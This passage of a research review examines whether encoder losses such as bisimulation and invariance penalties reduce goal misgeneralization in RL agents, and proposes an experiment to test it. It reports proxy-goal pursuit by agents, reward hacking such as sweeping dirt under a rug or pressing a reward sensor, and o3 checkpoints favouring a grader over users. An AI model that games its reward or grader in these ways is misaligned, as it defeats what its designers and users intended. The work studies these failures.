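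This fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument well. A fully informed expert walks straight to the cheese, so its demonstrations contain no examples of searching for it. The paper describes Maze and Heist as the hardest Procgen games for generalization, where most earlier methods had barely improved on random movement. Training Keshari's Heist agents for 25 million steps raised their return on training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random actions, but did not improve their return on unseen levels.

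### Recent results and missing tests

Recent Procgen results cannot be combined into a single ranking because they use different kinds of data. The blindfolded-expert agents learn from demonstrations. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) learns a world model from a million recorded steps per game and chooses training levels inside it. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses the usual 200 easy levels, but aims to stabilize value learning rather than make the encoder invariant. None of the three provides a direct comparison with DBC or IDAAC.

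Researchers also measure performance in different ways. Keshari examined the code behind 12 Procgen projects and found that 11 tested agents on unseen levels. Six of these 11 reported a running average collected during training instead of testing the final agent. Keshari recommends also reporting the score of random actions on both training and unseen levels, which helps readers tell whether a small gap between the two means only that the agent does badly on both.

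These comparisons omit several important methods. Mazoure and colleagues discuss DeepMDP, which predicts rewards and future encodings, but did not run it. Garcin and colleagues' dynamics prediction is only a partial substitute for it. Neither Garcin and colleagues nor Raileanu and Fergus tested an invariant-risk penalty or a multistep inverse model, although Procgen's numbered levels could supply the environment labels the penalty needs.

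Procgen results are also missing for the newer bisimulation methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested their revised metric only on the Control Suite and Meta-World, a set of robot manipulation tasks, and the published tests of VIBES used simulated robots. The poor Procgen results for DBC and MICo do not settle how the newer methods would perform. A useful test would compare training them on 200 levels with training them on 10,000 levels of the same games, since a loss that encourages memorization should do less harm when there are too many levels to memorize.

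## Which proxy features these representations keep

An agent can score well on unseen Procgen levels without having learned the right goal, because a proxy objective can coincide with reward in every level the generator produces. Whether an encoder keeps the proxy's features depends partly on its training objective and partly on the levels it trains on.

### A coin at the end of a corridor

The corridor has squares numbered from 0 to n, and its length n varies between levels. The agent starts at square 0, and p is its current square. It can only step right or grab, and a wall stops it at square n. Grabbing on the coin's square, k, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while grabbing anywhere else does nothing. In every training level the coin is against the wall, so k = n.

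One encoder outputs k − p, the distance to the coin, and another outputs n − p, the distance to the wall. With either encoder, the policy "step right until the encoding is 0, then grab" is optimal in every training level.

| Level | n | k | p | k − p | n − p | Reward for grabbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Training | 9 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Coin moved | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
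| Coin moved | 9 | 4 | 9 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

In the level with the moved coin, the agent with the first encoder grabs at square 4. The second encoder outputs 5 there, so its agent walks on to the wall and grabs where there is no coin. An encoder that averages the two outputs would give 2.5 at square 4 and 0 halfway between the coin and the wall.

All these encoders give the same output on every training image, so any loss computed from those outputs is also the same, whether it is a metric loss, self-prediction, reward prediction or an invariance penalty. Training on 10,000 corridor lengths instead of 200 does not change this if the coin is always at the wall. Which encoder the agent learns depends on other things, such as the network's design, its initial weights and how easy the coin is to see.

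The exact bisimulation metric doesn't have this problem, because it also compares states that no training level contains. Take the second and third rows of the table, which have the same distance to the wall. Grabbing pays 1 in one and 0 in the other. With c at 0.9, as in the earlier wallpaper example, the distance between them is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.153.

The second term compares a finished episode with one in which the coin is still five steps away. An encoder that outputs only n − p gives both states the same encoding, so it cannot match this distance.

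The exact metric doesn't depend only on k − p either. The agent is standing on the coin in both the first and third rows, but the two states are 0.09 apart because a step right takes the agent past the coin in one level and into the wall in the other. If the wall is farther away, its exact position makes no difference. The exact metric therefore keeps the distance to the coin and whether the wall is directly behind it.

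A loss computed on visited states cannot reflect the 0.153, because no training level contains the third row. Freed and colleagues' guarantee for VIBES has the same limit, because no collection of levels with k = n covers all histories and actions.

### Zero error on visited states

The corridor agent fails only after someone moves the coin, but a representation can also fail when the environment stays the same. Nachum and Yang (2021) give an example in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation with Contrastive Fourier Features*, which studies imitation of a target policy from recorded actions.

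Their MDP has six states and two actions, left and right. The only reward is 1 for going left in state s₄. The encoder maps state sₖ to k mod 3, so s₁ and s₄ share a code. The data contain both actions from every state the target policy visits. On those data, the code and the action predict the reward and the next code perfectly, so the bisimulation error is zero. An agent that imitates the target using these codes exactly matches the target's average behaviour for each code but performs much worse.

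The shared code for s₁ and s₄ shows how this can happen. Going left is rewarded in s₄ but not in s₁, so the reward error could not be zero if the data included transitions starting from s₁. The model predicts only the next code, so it cannot distinguish a transition to s₁ from one to s₄. A policy that averages over merged states can then reach states the target never visited, and this cannot be detected from the codes.

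Nachum and Yang fix this by predicting the actual next state instead of its code, which exposes the merger. In over half of the 60 Atari games tested, their methods improved on plain imitation by more than 40%. DeepMDP and Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) brought little improvement when the encoder was trained separately and then frozen. Training the encoder on the imitation loss as well helped both, but they still did worse than Nachum and Yang's methods.

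The remedy has a drawback when there are distractors, because predicting the next state then includes predicting the next frame of the video. It also doesn't help in the corridor. Because k = n throughout, the two encoders predict the next state equally well, so the better objective still can't distinguish them.

### Invariant causal prediction selects neither

Invariant causal prediction handles the same tie differently. Here, each corridor length is an environment, and the agent grabs once at a random square. The target is the reward, and the candidate causes are k − p and n − p. The reward is 1 at distance 0 and 0 everywhere else, so no straight line fits it. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) extended the method to nonlinear relationships, although no test for them can guarantee its error rate without further assumptions.

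With enough data, the sets fare as follows:

- The empty set fails, because a random grab pays 20% of the time when n is 4 and 10% of the time when n is 9.
- The set {k − p} passes, because the coin's distance determines the reward in the same way in every level.
- The set {n − p} passes for the same reason.
- The set containing both passes too.

No variable appears in every accepted set, so the method selects nothing. The guarantee of Peters and colleagues against false causes holds, but only because an empty set contains no causes. The empty set is useless as a representation, since a policy that sees neither distance cannot tell when to grab. It is still a better diagnosis than a metric loss gives, because training with a metric loss produces an encoder even when another would have fitted equally well, and gives no sign of this.

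Heinze-Deml and colleagues encountered the same problem in real data when they looked for causes of national fertility rates among nine variables, using continents as environments. Infant mortality and under-five mortality are so closely correlated that either can often replace the other. One accepted set contained only under-five mortality, while the other two contained infant mortality along with other variables, so the intersection of the three sets was empty.

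Their solution is to report defining sets. A defining set shares at least one variable with every accepted set, and no smaller subset of it does. The fertility data gave seven, one containing only the two mortality rates. At least one of these rates is therefore a cause with high probability, but the data don't show which. The accepted models gave different predictions for changing either rate alone, but all predicted higher fertility when both rose together.

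In the corridor, the defining set is {k − p, n − p}. A designer can use it to identify the two variables that the next batch of levels needs to separate.

### Moving the coin in a few levels

One level with n = 9 and k = 4 is enough, in principle, to distinguish {k − p} from {n − p}. Grabbing five squares from the wall earns a reward there but never does in the original levels, so the set {n − p} now fails. The accepted sets are {k − p} and the set with both variables, and their intersection is {k − p}. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) states the general rule that interventions that reduce the number of invariant sets enlarge the set of causes the method identifies. New wallpaper or longer corridors would not help, because they leave both {n − p} and {k − p} invariant.

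In the same level, a metric loss can penalize an encoder that outputs n − p, because that encoder gives the second and third rows of the table the same encoding although their rewards for grabbing differ by 1. But the agent has to grab at the coin to record that difference. A policy that walks to the wall passes the coin without grabbing, and learns only that grabbing at this wall earns no reward. It needs some exploration to find out where grabbing is rewarded.

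How much a few such levels matter also depends on what training optimizes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best return in the new level is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and the wall-seeking policy earns 0. If such levels are rare, this failure hardly lowers the average return, so training can leave the policy uncorrected. The policy's regret in that level, meaning the gap between the best possible return and its own, is 0.66 however rare the level is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that goal misgeneralization cannot occur when training approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. This remedy changes the training objective and the choice of levels, and works with any encoder that can represent the coin.

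### Useful means

The wall is irrelevant to reward except as an obstacle, so a good enough encoder could mostly drop it. Other proxies are more relevant to reward. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Keys are not rewarding in themselves, but the number the agent holds affects its future reward, so it is a causal ancestor of reward.

The block-MDP abstraction of Zhang and colleagues rightly keeps variables such as the keys. An encoder that discarded them would give the same encoding to a state where the agent can open the chest in front of it and a state where it can't.

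If every training level has more chests than keys, each extra key lets the agent open another chest, so "collect every key" and "open as many chests as possible" call for nearly the same behaviour. Ignoring discounting, and with no more keys to find, the value of a state is the smaller of K, the number of keys held, and C, the number of closed chests. With ten closed chests, holding three keys is worth 3 and holding one is worth 1. With one closed chest, both are worth 1, because keys beyond the first add no value.

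The exact bisimulation metric also handles this case correctly. When one chest is left and surplus keys do nothing, a state with one key and a state with three are bisimilar, so the distance between them is zero. But an encoder trained only where keys were scarce has learned to keep those states far apart, and it may still do so when keys are plentiful.

Even if the encoder represented the numbers of keys and chests perfectly, the policy could still have learned to pursue keys. Any encoding that lets the agent do this task well also lets it pursue the wrong goal, whereas with the wall one can at least hope to find an encoding in which the wrong goal is hard to express. The remedy for the keys therefore has to come from levels in which keys outnumber chests, or from some other influence on the policy.

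### When the reward measures the wrong thing

So far the reward has been correct. Suppose instead that a cleaning robot earns a reward of 1 for every step in which its camera detects no dirt. The robot can vacuum the dirt up or sweep it under a rug. The designer wants a clean room, but a room with dirt under the rug earns the same reward. If nothing ever brings the dirt back out, the two states also have the same future rewards whatever the robot does, so their bisimulation distance is zero.

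When the measured reward omits something the designer cared about, the failure differs from goal misgeneralization because the agent is pursuing exactly the reward it was trained on. Bisimulation can make this failure harder to correct. The ideal encoder that Zhang and colleagues describe keeps only the causal ancestors of the measured reward, so it may merge states that differ only in what the designer cared about.

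Suppose the designer writes a new reward that is 1 for a clean room and 0 for a room with hidden dirt. If the merged states are split evenly between the two, the best prediction from the old encoding is 0.5 for all of them, and a policy on the frozen encoder can't respond to the difference. More training rooms would not have helped, because the camera's reading determines the original reward in the same way in all of them. A method that compares environments to find unstable causes of the measured reward can't detect that the reward measures the wrong thing.

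The developers of these methods acknowledge this limit when they discuss transfer. The encoder in Zhang and colleagues' walking example would not help teach the robot to pick objects up or to stop knocking them over, unless the objects had got in its way and so affected the walking reward. Freed and colleagues warn that information discarded for one task "may be essential for another". They contrast VIBES with large world models that learn from unlabelled video before anyone specifies a task. Those models keep more information, but they are much larger and need much larger datasets.

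*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* trained DBC in a two-dimensional maze with two different rewards. The first depended on the distance to a fixed point, so both coordinates mattered. The second depended only on the horizontal coordinate, and the encoder became much less sensitive to the vertical one. If a designer had wanted the agent to reach the fixed point but had mistakenly written the second reward, the encoder would have lost much of the information needed to correct the mistake.

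### Encoders trained without reward

An encoder that never sees the reward cannot inherit its mistakes. Multistep inverse models are one example. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* studies another, based on empowerment, which measures how many different behaviours an agent can carry out that lead to distinguishable outcomes. If Z is a skill, meaning one of a family of policies, and S⁺ is a later state, the empowerment of a starting state s₀ is

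max over the choice of skills of I(Z; S⁺ | s₀),

where I is the information that the later state gives about which skill the agent used. In practice, a network learns to identify the skill from the starting state and a later one, and its encoding of the later state serves as the representation.

The paper proves that a version of this representation distinguishes any two states that differ in something the agent controls, or in something that affects what it controls. The proof assumes that those parts of the state change deterministically and that, for any two such states, the agent can reach both from some third state in a set number of steps. In three simulated environments, the learned representation varied about a thousand times more with the relevant parts of the state than with added noise.

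Such an encoder should keep information about dirt under the rug, because the robot can put dirt there. The corrected reward could then use that information, but the robot's original policy would still sweep dirt under the rug because it learned from the wrong reward.

The result is less helpful for proxies. The encoding keeps the wall because it blocks movement, and keys because the agent can pick them up. It is less certain to keep the coin's position. If grabbing the coin removes it from view, its position determines what the grab action does, so it counts as affecting something the agent controls. If the coin gives reward but stays where it is, a strict reward-free encoder may discard its position, as with the ball that the robot could touch but not move, leaving the policy with only the wall to aim for. The proof covers neither case, because no starting state leads to both coin positions.

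In the corridor, an encoder trained without reward can also use the wall's position to represent the coin's if k = n in all the data. Its practical advantage is that it can learn from levels nobody has assigned rewards to, including ones with the coin in other places, and it may then represent the two distances separately. But if the agent earns rewards only in levels with k = n, a policy can earn the same return using either distance, so the rewards don't determine which one it uses.

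### Fewer wrong goals to choose from

An encoder may be useful even if it doesn't identify the right goal, because removing the background video, the lighting and the wall's colour leaves the policy fewer features from which to learn a wrong goal. How much this helps depends on which features the encoder removes.

A loss computed on visited states can identify a feature as irrelevant only if the feature and the reward diverged somewhere in training. A policy that pursued the feature would have earned less reward there, so ordinary reinforcement learning already provided some evidence against it. The features that never diverged from reward are the best candidates for a proxy objective, and such a loss provides no incentive to remove them.

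The reply is stronger when the coincidence is close but imperfect. Suppose a lamp hangs over the coin in 95% of levels and somewhere else in the rest. A policy that goes to the lamp misses only about 5% of the return, and training may stop before correcting that. An extra loss term that pushes the encoder to discard the lamp could then help. Invariance penalties could similarly help with a cue that predicts reward well in every room but by a different rule in each.

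Reward-free encoders can drop even a feature that coincides perfectly with reward, if the agent cannot control it. For example, they can drop a clock on the wall if the policy that collected the data ignored it. However, the agent cannot make the clock show a particular time. Relying on the clock may make the agent act at the wrong moment, but the clock is then usually a spurious feature and not a goal. Walls the agent can reach and keys it can collect are more plausible goals, and these encoders are designed to keep them.

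Ruling out a wrong goal also helps only if the agent would otherwise have adopted it. If 100 ordinary training runs produce 30 agents that seek the coin, 60 that seek the wall and 10 that seek the lamp, removing the lamp from the encoding adds at most 10 coin-seekers. It adds none if those 10 runs produce wall-seekers instead.

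## Do agents trained this way adopt fewer proxy goals?

The main papers on bisimulation losses, invariance penalties and multistep inverse models don't answer this question. They report return, prediction error or what the encoding contains, but not which goal an agent pursues when a proxy and the intended goal require different actions. The experiments that do measure this mostly use agents with ordinary encoders, but they still show how much evidence an agent needs before it drops a proxy and how much of the choice could depend on the encoder.

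### CoinRun with the coin moved

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

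The success rate alone can hide this failure. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training, and its agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. However, a baseline that just moved right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. If a true coin-seeker would always succeed, the trained agent gained only

(59.13 − 55.50) / (100 − 55.50) ≈ 8%

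of the possible improvement over accidental pickups. Even this may be too generous, since the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

A little variation in the coin's position during training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often, and larger shares helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. Neither experiment used a special encoder loss, so a designer who can move the coin may not need one.

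Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's actor and critic had learned different proxies. The actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave much higher values to images from the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic typically gave the highest value just before it.

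Both halves used the output of the same image encoder, which therefore supported two different proxies at once. So even when an encoder keeps the right information, that does not determine how the policy will use it.

### Mazes, keys and chests

In their first maze task, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, and enlarged the region step by step. The agents got better at finding cheese in random places, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers because the corner no longer predicted the cheese's location perfectly. It also means the 2% figure from CoinRun isn't a general rule.

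In the second maze, the agent trained to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. In the test, it could choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour rather than shape.

An encoder could plausibly change this result. Training on images with randomly altered colours would make yellow less useful, so the agent would probably go for the red line instead. That would be correct only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training levels contain no evidence of which was intended.

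The last experiment rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Sometimes the agent even spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. A better encoder might prevent that mistake by representing a displayed key differently from one lying in the maze. It would still have to encode the display, which shows whether the agent can open a chest. The agent would also still hoard real keys, because the encoder has to represent those too.

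### Which feature an agent comes to pursue

When two features always occur together in training, which one an agent pursues depends on its network and training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent trained for 3 million steps to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most then trained for another 3 million steps, usually with a different object as the goal. Brown and Young tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects in new mazes, counting how often an agent reached each object first in 100 episodes per pair.

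The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. A model that gives each object a single score correctly predicted the more frequent choice for about 90% of the pairs not used to fit it. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour; crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour, so there is no simple rule for which of the two an image network will prefer.

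Earlier goals also persisted. If both training stages used a cross, the agent came to value crosses more and learned less about the second object's colour. Brown and Young model this by treating preferences as a few numbers that training adjusts until the goal is attractive enough. In a simplified version, an object's attraction is the sum of a weight for its colour and a weight for its shape, and training raises both equally until they add up to 1:

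- Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 0.5 each.
- Further training on a black cross starts from a total of 0.5, so it adds 0.25 to cross and 0.25 to black. Cross ends at 0.75 and black at 0.25.
- Training on a black cross alone would have given each 0.5.

This is the best reason to expect an encoder loss to affect goals. A loss that makes one feature easier to use early in training could influence what the agent pursues long afterwards. But it could just as easily favour the proxy, because nothing in these losses identifies the feature the designer intended. The order of training may matter too. If the pattern carries over to CoinRun, moving the coin would help more early in training than late, when the agent has already learned to run right.

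### The nearest tests of causal and invariant methods

Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across varied environments might help an agent find the true cause of its reward, but they did not test this. Causal methods have come close to such a test without separating the goal of reaching the coin from that of running right. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) trained on 500 CoinRun levels and tested on harder ones. Its model reconstructed newly introduced enemies, while the baselines did not. This is evidence of better capability, but it doesn't show which goal the agent learned, because noticing enemies would be just as useful to an agent that had learned only to run right.

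Research on learned rewards is more relevant to proxy goals because it applies invariance to the goal itself. But the 2024 method for learning causally invariant reward functions uses comparisons between demonstrations from several settings, so it can't distinguish two goals that coincide in all of those settings.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined the internal state of CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their results suggest that this state did not represent the coin at all. An agent that uses it to judge whether a level is unfamiliar will not notice that the coin has moved. Trinh and colleagues warn that ignoring everything that isn't immediately relevant to reward is risky.

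That warning applies directly to encoders designed to discard irrelevant detail, since they may drop a coin that always lies at the wall. An encoder that also has to reconstruct the image is more likely to keep the coin, but it will keep the scenery too. Some irrelevant detail could be worth accepting in an agent that someone may later need to correct.

Imitation learning has a similar problem called causal confusion, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). A network that learns to drive by copying a person may predict braking from the brake light on the dashboard. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never start to brake. Giving the imitator more information can therefore make it drive worse.

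Their remedy is to train one policy that can work with any subset of the input variables, including subsets without the light. They then find the right subset by either asking the expert what to do in selected states or running the policy with different subsets and comparing the rewards.

In CoinRun, the same approach could train a policy to use either the distance to the coin or the distance to the wall. A few levels with the coin moved would then show which one to use. For this to work, the encoder would have to represent the two distances separately, but the evidence for choosing between them would still come from the new levels or from the expert.

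### Choosing training levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues address the same problem without changing the encoder, by training the agent on levels where its regret is high. If the agent can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore falls at most ε short of the optimal return in any level, including every level where the cheese has moved.

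Maximizing the worst-case return would not give this guarantee. If the agent cannot reach the cheese in one maze, the worst-case return is zero whatever it does, so it can ignore the cheese in every other maze. Regret in the impossible maze is also zero, so a regret-based method instead selects mazes where the agent could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds, using PPO agents:

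- **Cheese in the corner.** The proxy is to go to the top left corner, where the cheese usually lies.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The proxy is to go to the dish, which usually holds the cheese.
- **Keys and chests.** The proxy is to collect keys. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

They varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy can reduce reward, from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. With domain randomization, which is ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training for the corner and the keys, and about 1% for the dish.

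The regret-based methods keep a store of levels on which the agent seems to have high regret. One, a robust version of prioritized level replay, can only reuse levels it has already drawn. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels, so one useful level can lead to many. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, every regret-based method avoided the proxy in the corner task. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels.

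Computing exact regret requires a program that solves each level, which is rarely available outside simple games. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved on a level instead of the best possible return. Suppose the best possible return is 3, but the agent has never got more than 1 and currently gets 1. The estimated regret is 0 and the true regret is 2, so the method drops a level it should keep. In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization.

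Selection also requires some levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Without any, ACCEL succeeded only in a variant whose edits could create them. The method assumes that the reward is correct in these rare levels, although a designer is most likely to have overlooked something in unusual situations.

The agents in these experiments saw a 15-by-15 grid of yes-or-no values, with no wallpaper, lighting or background video. This input contained almost nothing that invariance and bisimulation losses are meant to remove, yet the agents still learned the proxies. Although the paper doesn't make this point, the result is fairly strong evidence that removing visual distractions isn't enough to prevent proxy goals. It doesn't rule out a benefit from these losses with camera images, where a small coin may be much harder to see than a wall.

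### When the reward signal is what stays the same

Even if a designer varies the environments so thoroughly that no wall, corner or lamp predicts reward in all of them, the process that computes the reward still predicts it. This is a problem for invariance methods, which look for features whose relation to reward never changes and so may select that process.

A touch sensor on the ball might trigger the robot's reward. The sensor registers every touch in one room but misses 10% of them in another. The chance of reward after a touch is therefore 1 in the first room and 0.9 in the second, while the chance of reward after a positive reading is 1 in both. If the robot can observe both the touch and the reading, invariant causal prediction rejects the touch and selects the reading. This is correct, since the reading directly causes the reward. But the designer wanted the robot to touch the ball,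 and a robot that pursues the reading might learn to press the sensor some other way. Adding rooms with other sensor faults gives the method more evidence for selecting the reading.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues raise a similar concern in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their mathematical framework describes which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. They predict that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

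*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, shows how this could happen. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that reason about how to get reward and those that don't. The kind that gets more reward becomes more common, and learning in one environment partly transfers to others. Suppose training in each environment has a tenth as much effect on every other environment as on its own. With 11 environments, reward-seeking is then reinforced 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2 times as strongly in each as it would be if that environment were used alone. Training in other environments doesn't reinforce a trick that works in only one. Reward-seeking can therefore start out rarer and still become dominant when training is more varied.

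This result holds only if reward-seeking performs better on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. The post calls some of its other assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve attempts that reason about reward. One commenter points out that arithmetic also transfers widely and isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of "find the coin wherever it is", which works in every CoinRun level. Varied training favours general strategies, and pursuing the intended goal may well be one of them.

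Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose what the grader favored more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and found no effect. The two models were trained differently, so the failed replication limits how far the finding generalizes but doesn't refute it.

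*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examined representations more directly, by tracking a language model's internal features during reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether training made it more or less active, though the size and course of the change differed between features. The published comparison is small, with one feature positively correlated with reward, one negatively correlated and one neutral control. If the pattern holds for game-playing agents, it offers little help with a perfect proxy, because the coin and the wall have the same correlation with reward when they always appear together.

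All this applies only partly to encoders. A language model can reason about its grader in words, whereas a CoinRun agent can pursue the reward signal only if some trace of it appears on the screen. An encoder that keeps the causal ancestors of reward will keep any such trace. An encoder trained to predict actions may drop the trace if the agent can't influence it, but the concern is with signals the agent can influence.

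### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would vary the encoder loss and the share of distinguishing levels separately, and keep the agent, network size, normalization, level generator and training time the same. The encoder could train with:

- no extra loss
- self-prediction and reward prediction
- those two losses plus a bisimulation metric loss
- an invariance penalty, with levels grouped by where the coin is
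- a multistep inverse model
- altered images.

Each of these would run with distinguishing levels making up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of training.

The invariance penalty needs its own control. Suppose 2% of the levels have a moved coin and are treated as a separate environment. The usual objective averages the loss within each environment and adds the averages, so these levels get half the total weight. This weighting alone could teach the agent to seek the coin, so another agent should be trained with the same weights but no penalty.

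The test also has to score competence separately from the choice of goal. Suppose two agents each collect the moved coin in 20 of 100 episodes. The first runs past it to the wall in 60 episodes and gets stuck in 20, while the second runs past it in 5 and gets stuck in 75. In the episodes where they reach either the coin or the wall, the first chooses the coin 25% of the time and the second 80%. The coin should lie off the usual route, and an invisible coin in the same place would show how often an agent hits it by accident.

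Langosco and colleagues' formal definition makes the same distinction. In a 20-by-20 grid, it assigned a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to paths that led to the wrong goal, and 6.7% to paths from a policy that no longer navigated competently. The calculation takes too much computation for CoinRun, so counting outcomes is more practical there.

After training, the researchers should check whether a small network can predict the coin's position from the encoding. If it can't, the encoder has discarded that information. If it can and the agent still runs past the coin, the problem is in the policy. Retraining only the policy on levels with moved coins would then show whether the mistake can be corrected without changing the encoder.

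| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer proxy goals even with no distinguishing levels | The loss changes which of two equally good features the agent uses |
| Fewer proxy goals only when there are some distinguishing levels | The loss helps the agent learn from rare evidence |
| Better competence but the same choice of goal | The loss makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal |

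The first result would be easy to misread, because a loss that makes shape easier to learn than colour would look like a success in the yellow-line maze if the designer wanted lines. The scoring should therefore count the line as correct in half the tasks and the colour in the other half. A loss that only makes shape easier to learn would then have no net effect on the score.

The main obstacle is computing time. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of training runs that end with a proxy goal takes roughly 100 runs per condition. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours for each run, so the 30 combinations above would take about 90,000 GPU-hours. Experiments could start with small mazes drawn as images, which would take less computing time, and use full CoinRun runs only for the losses that make a difference in the mazes.
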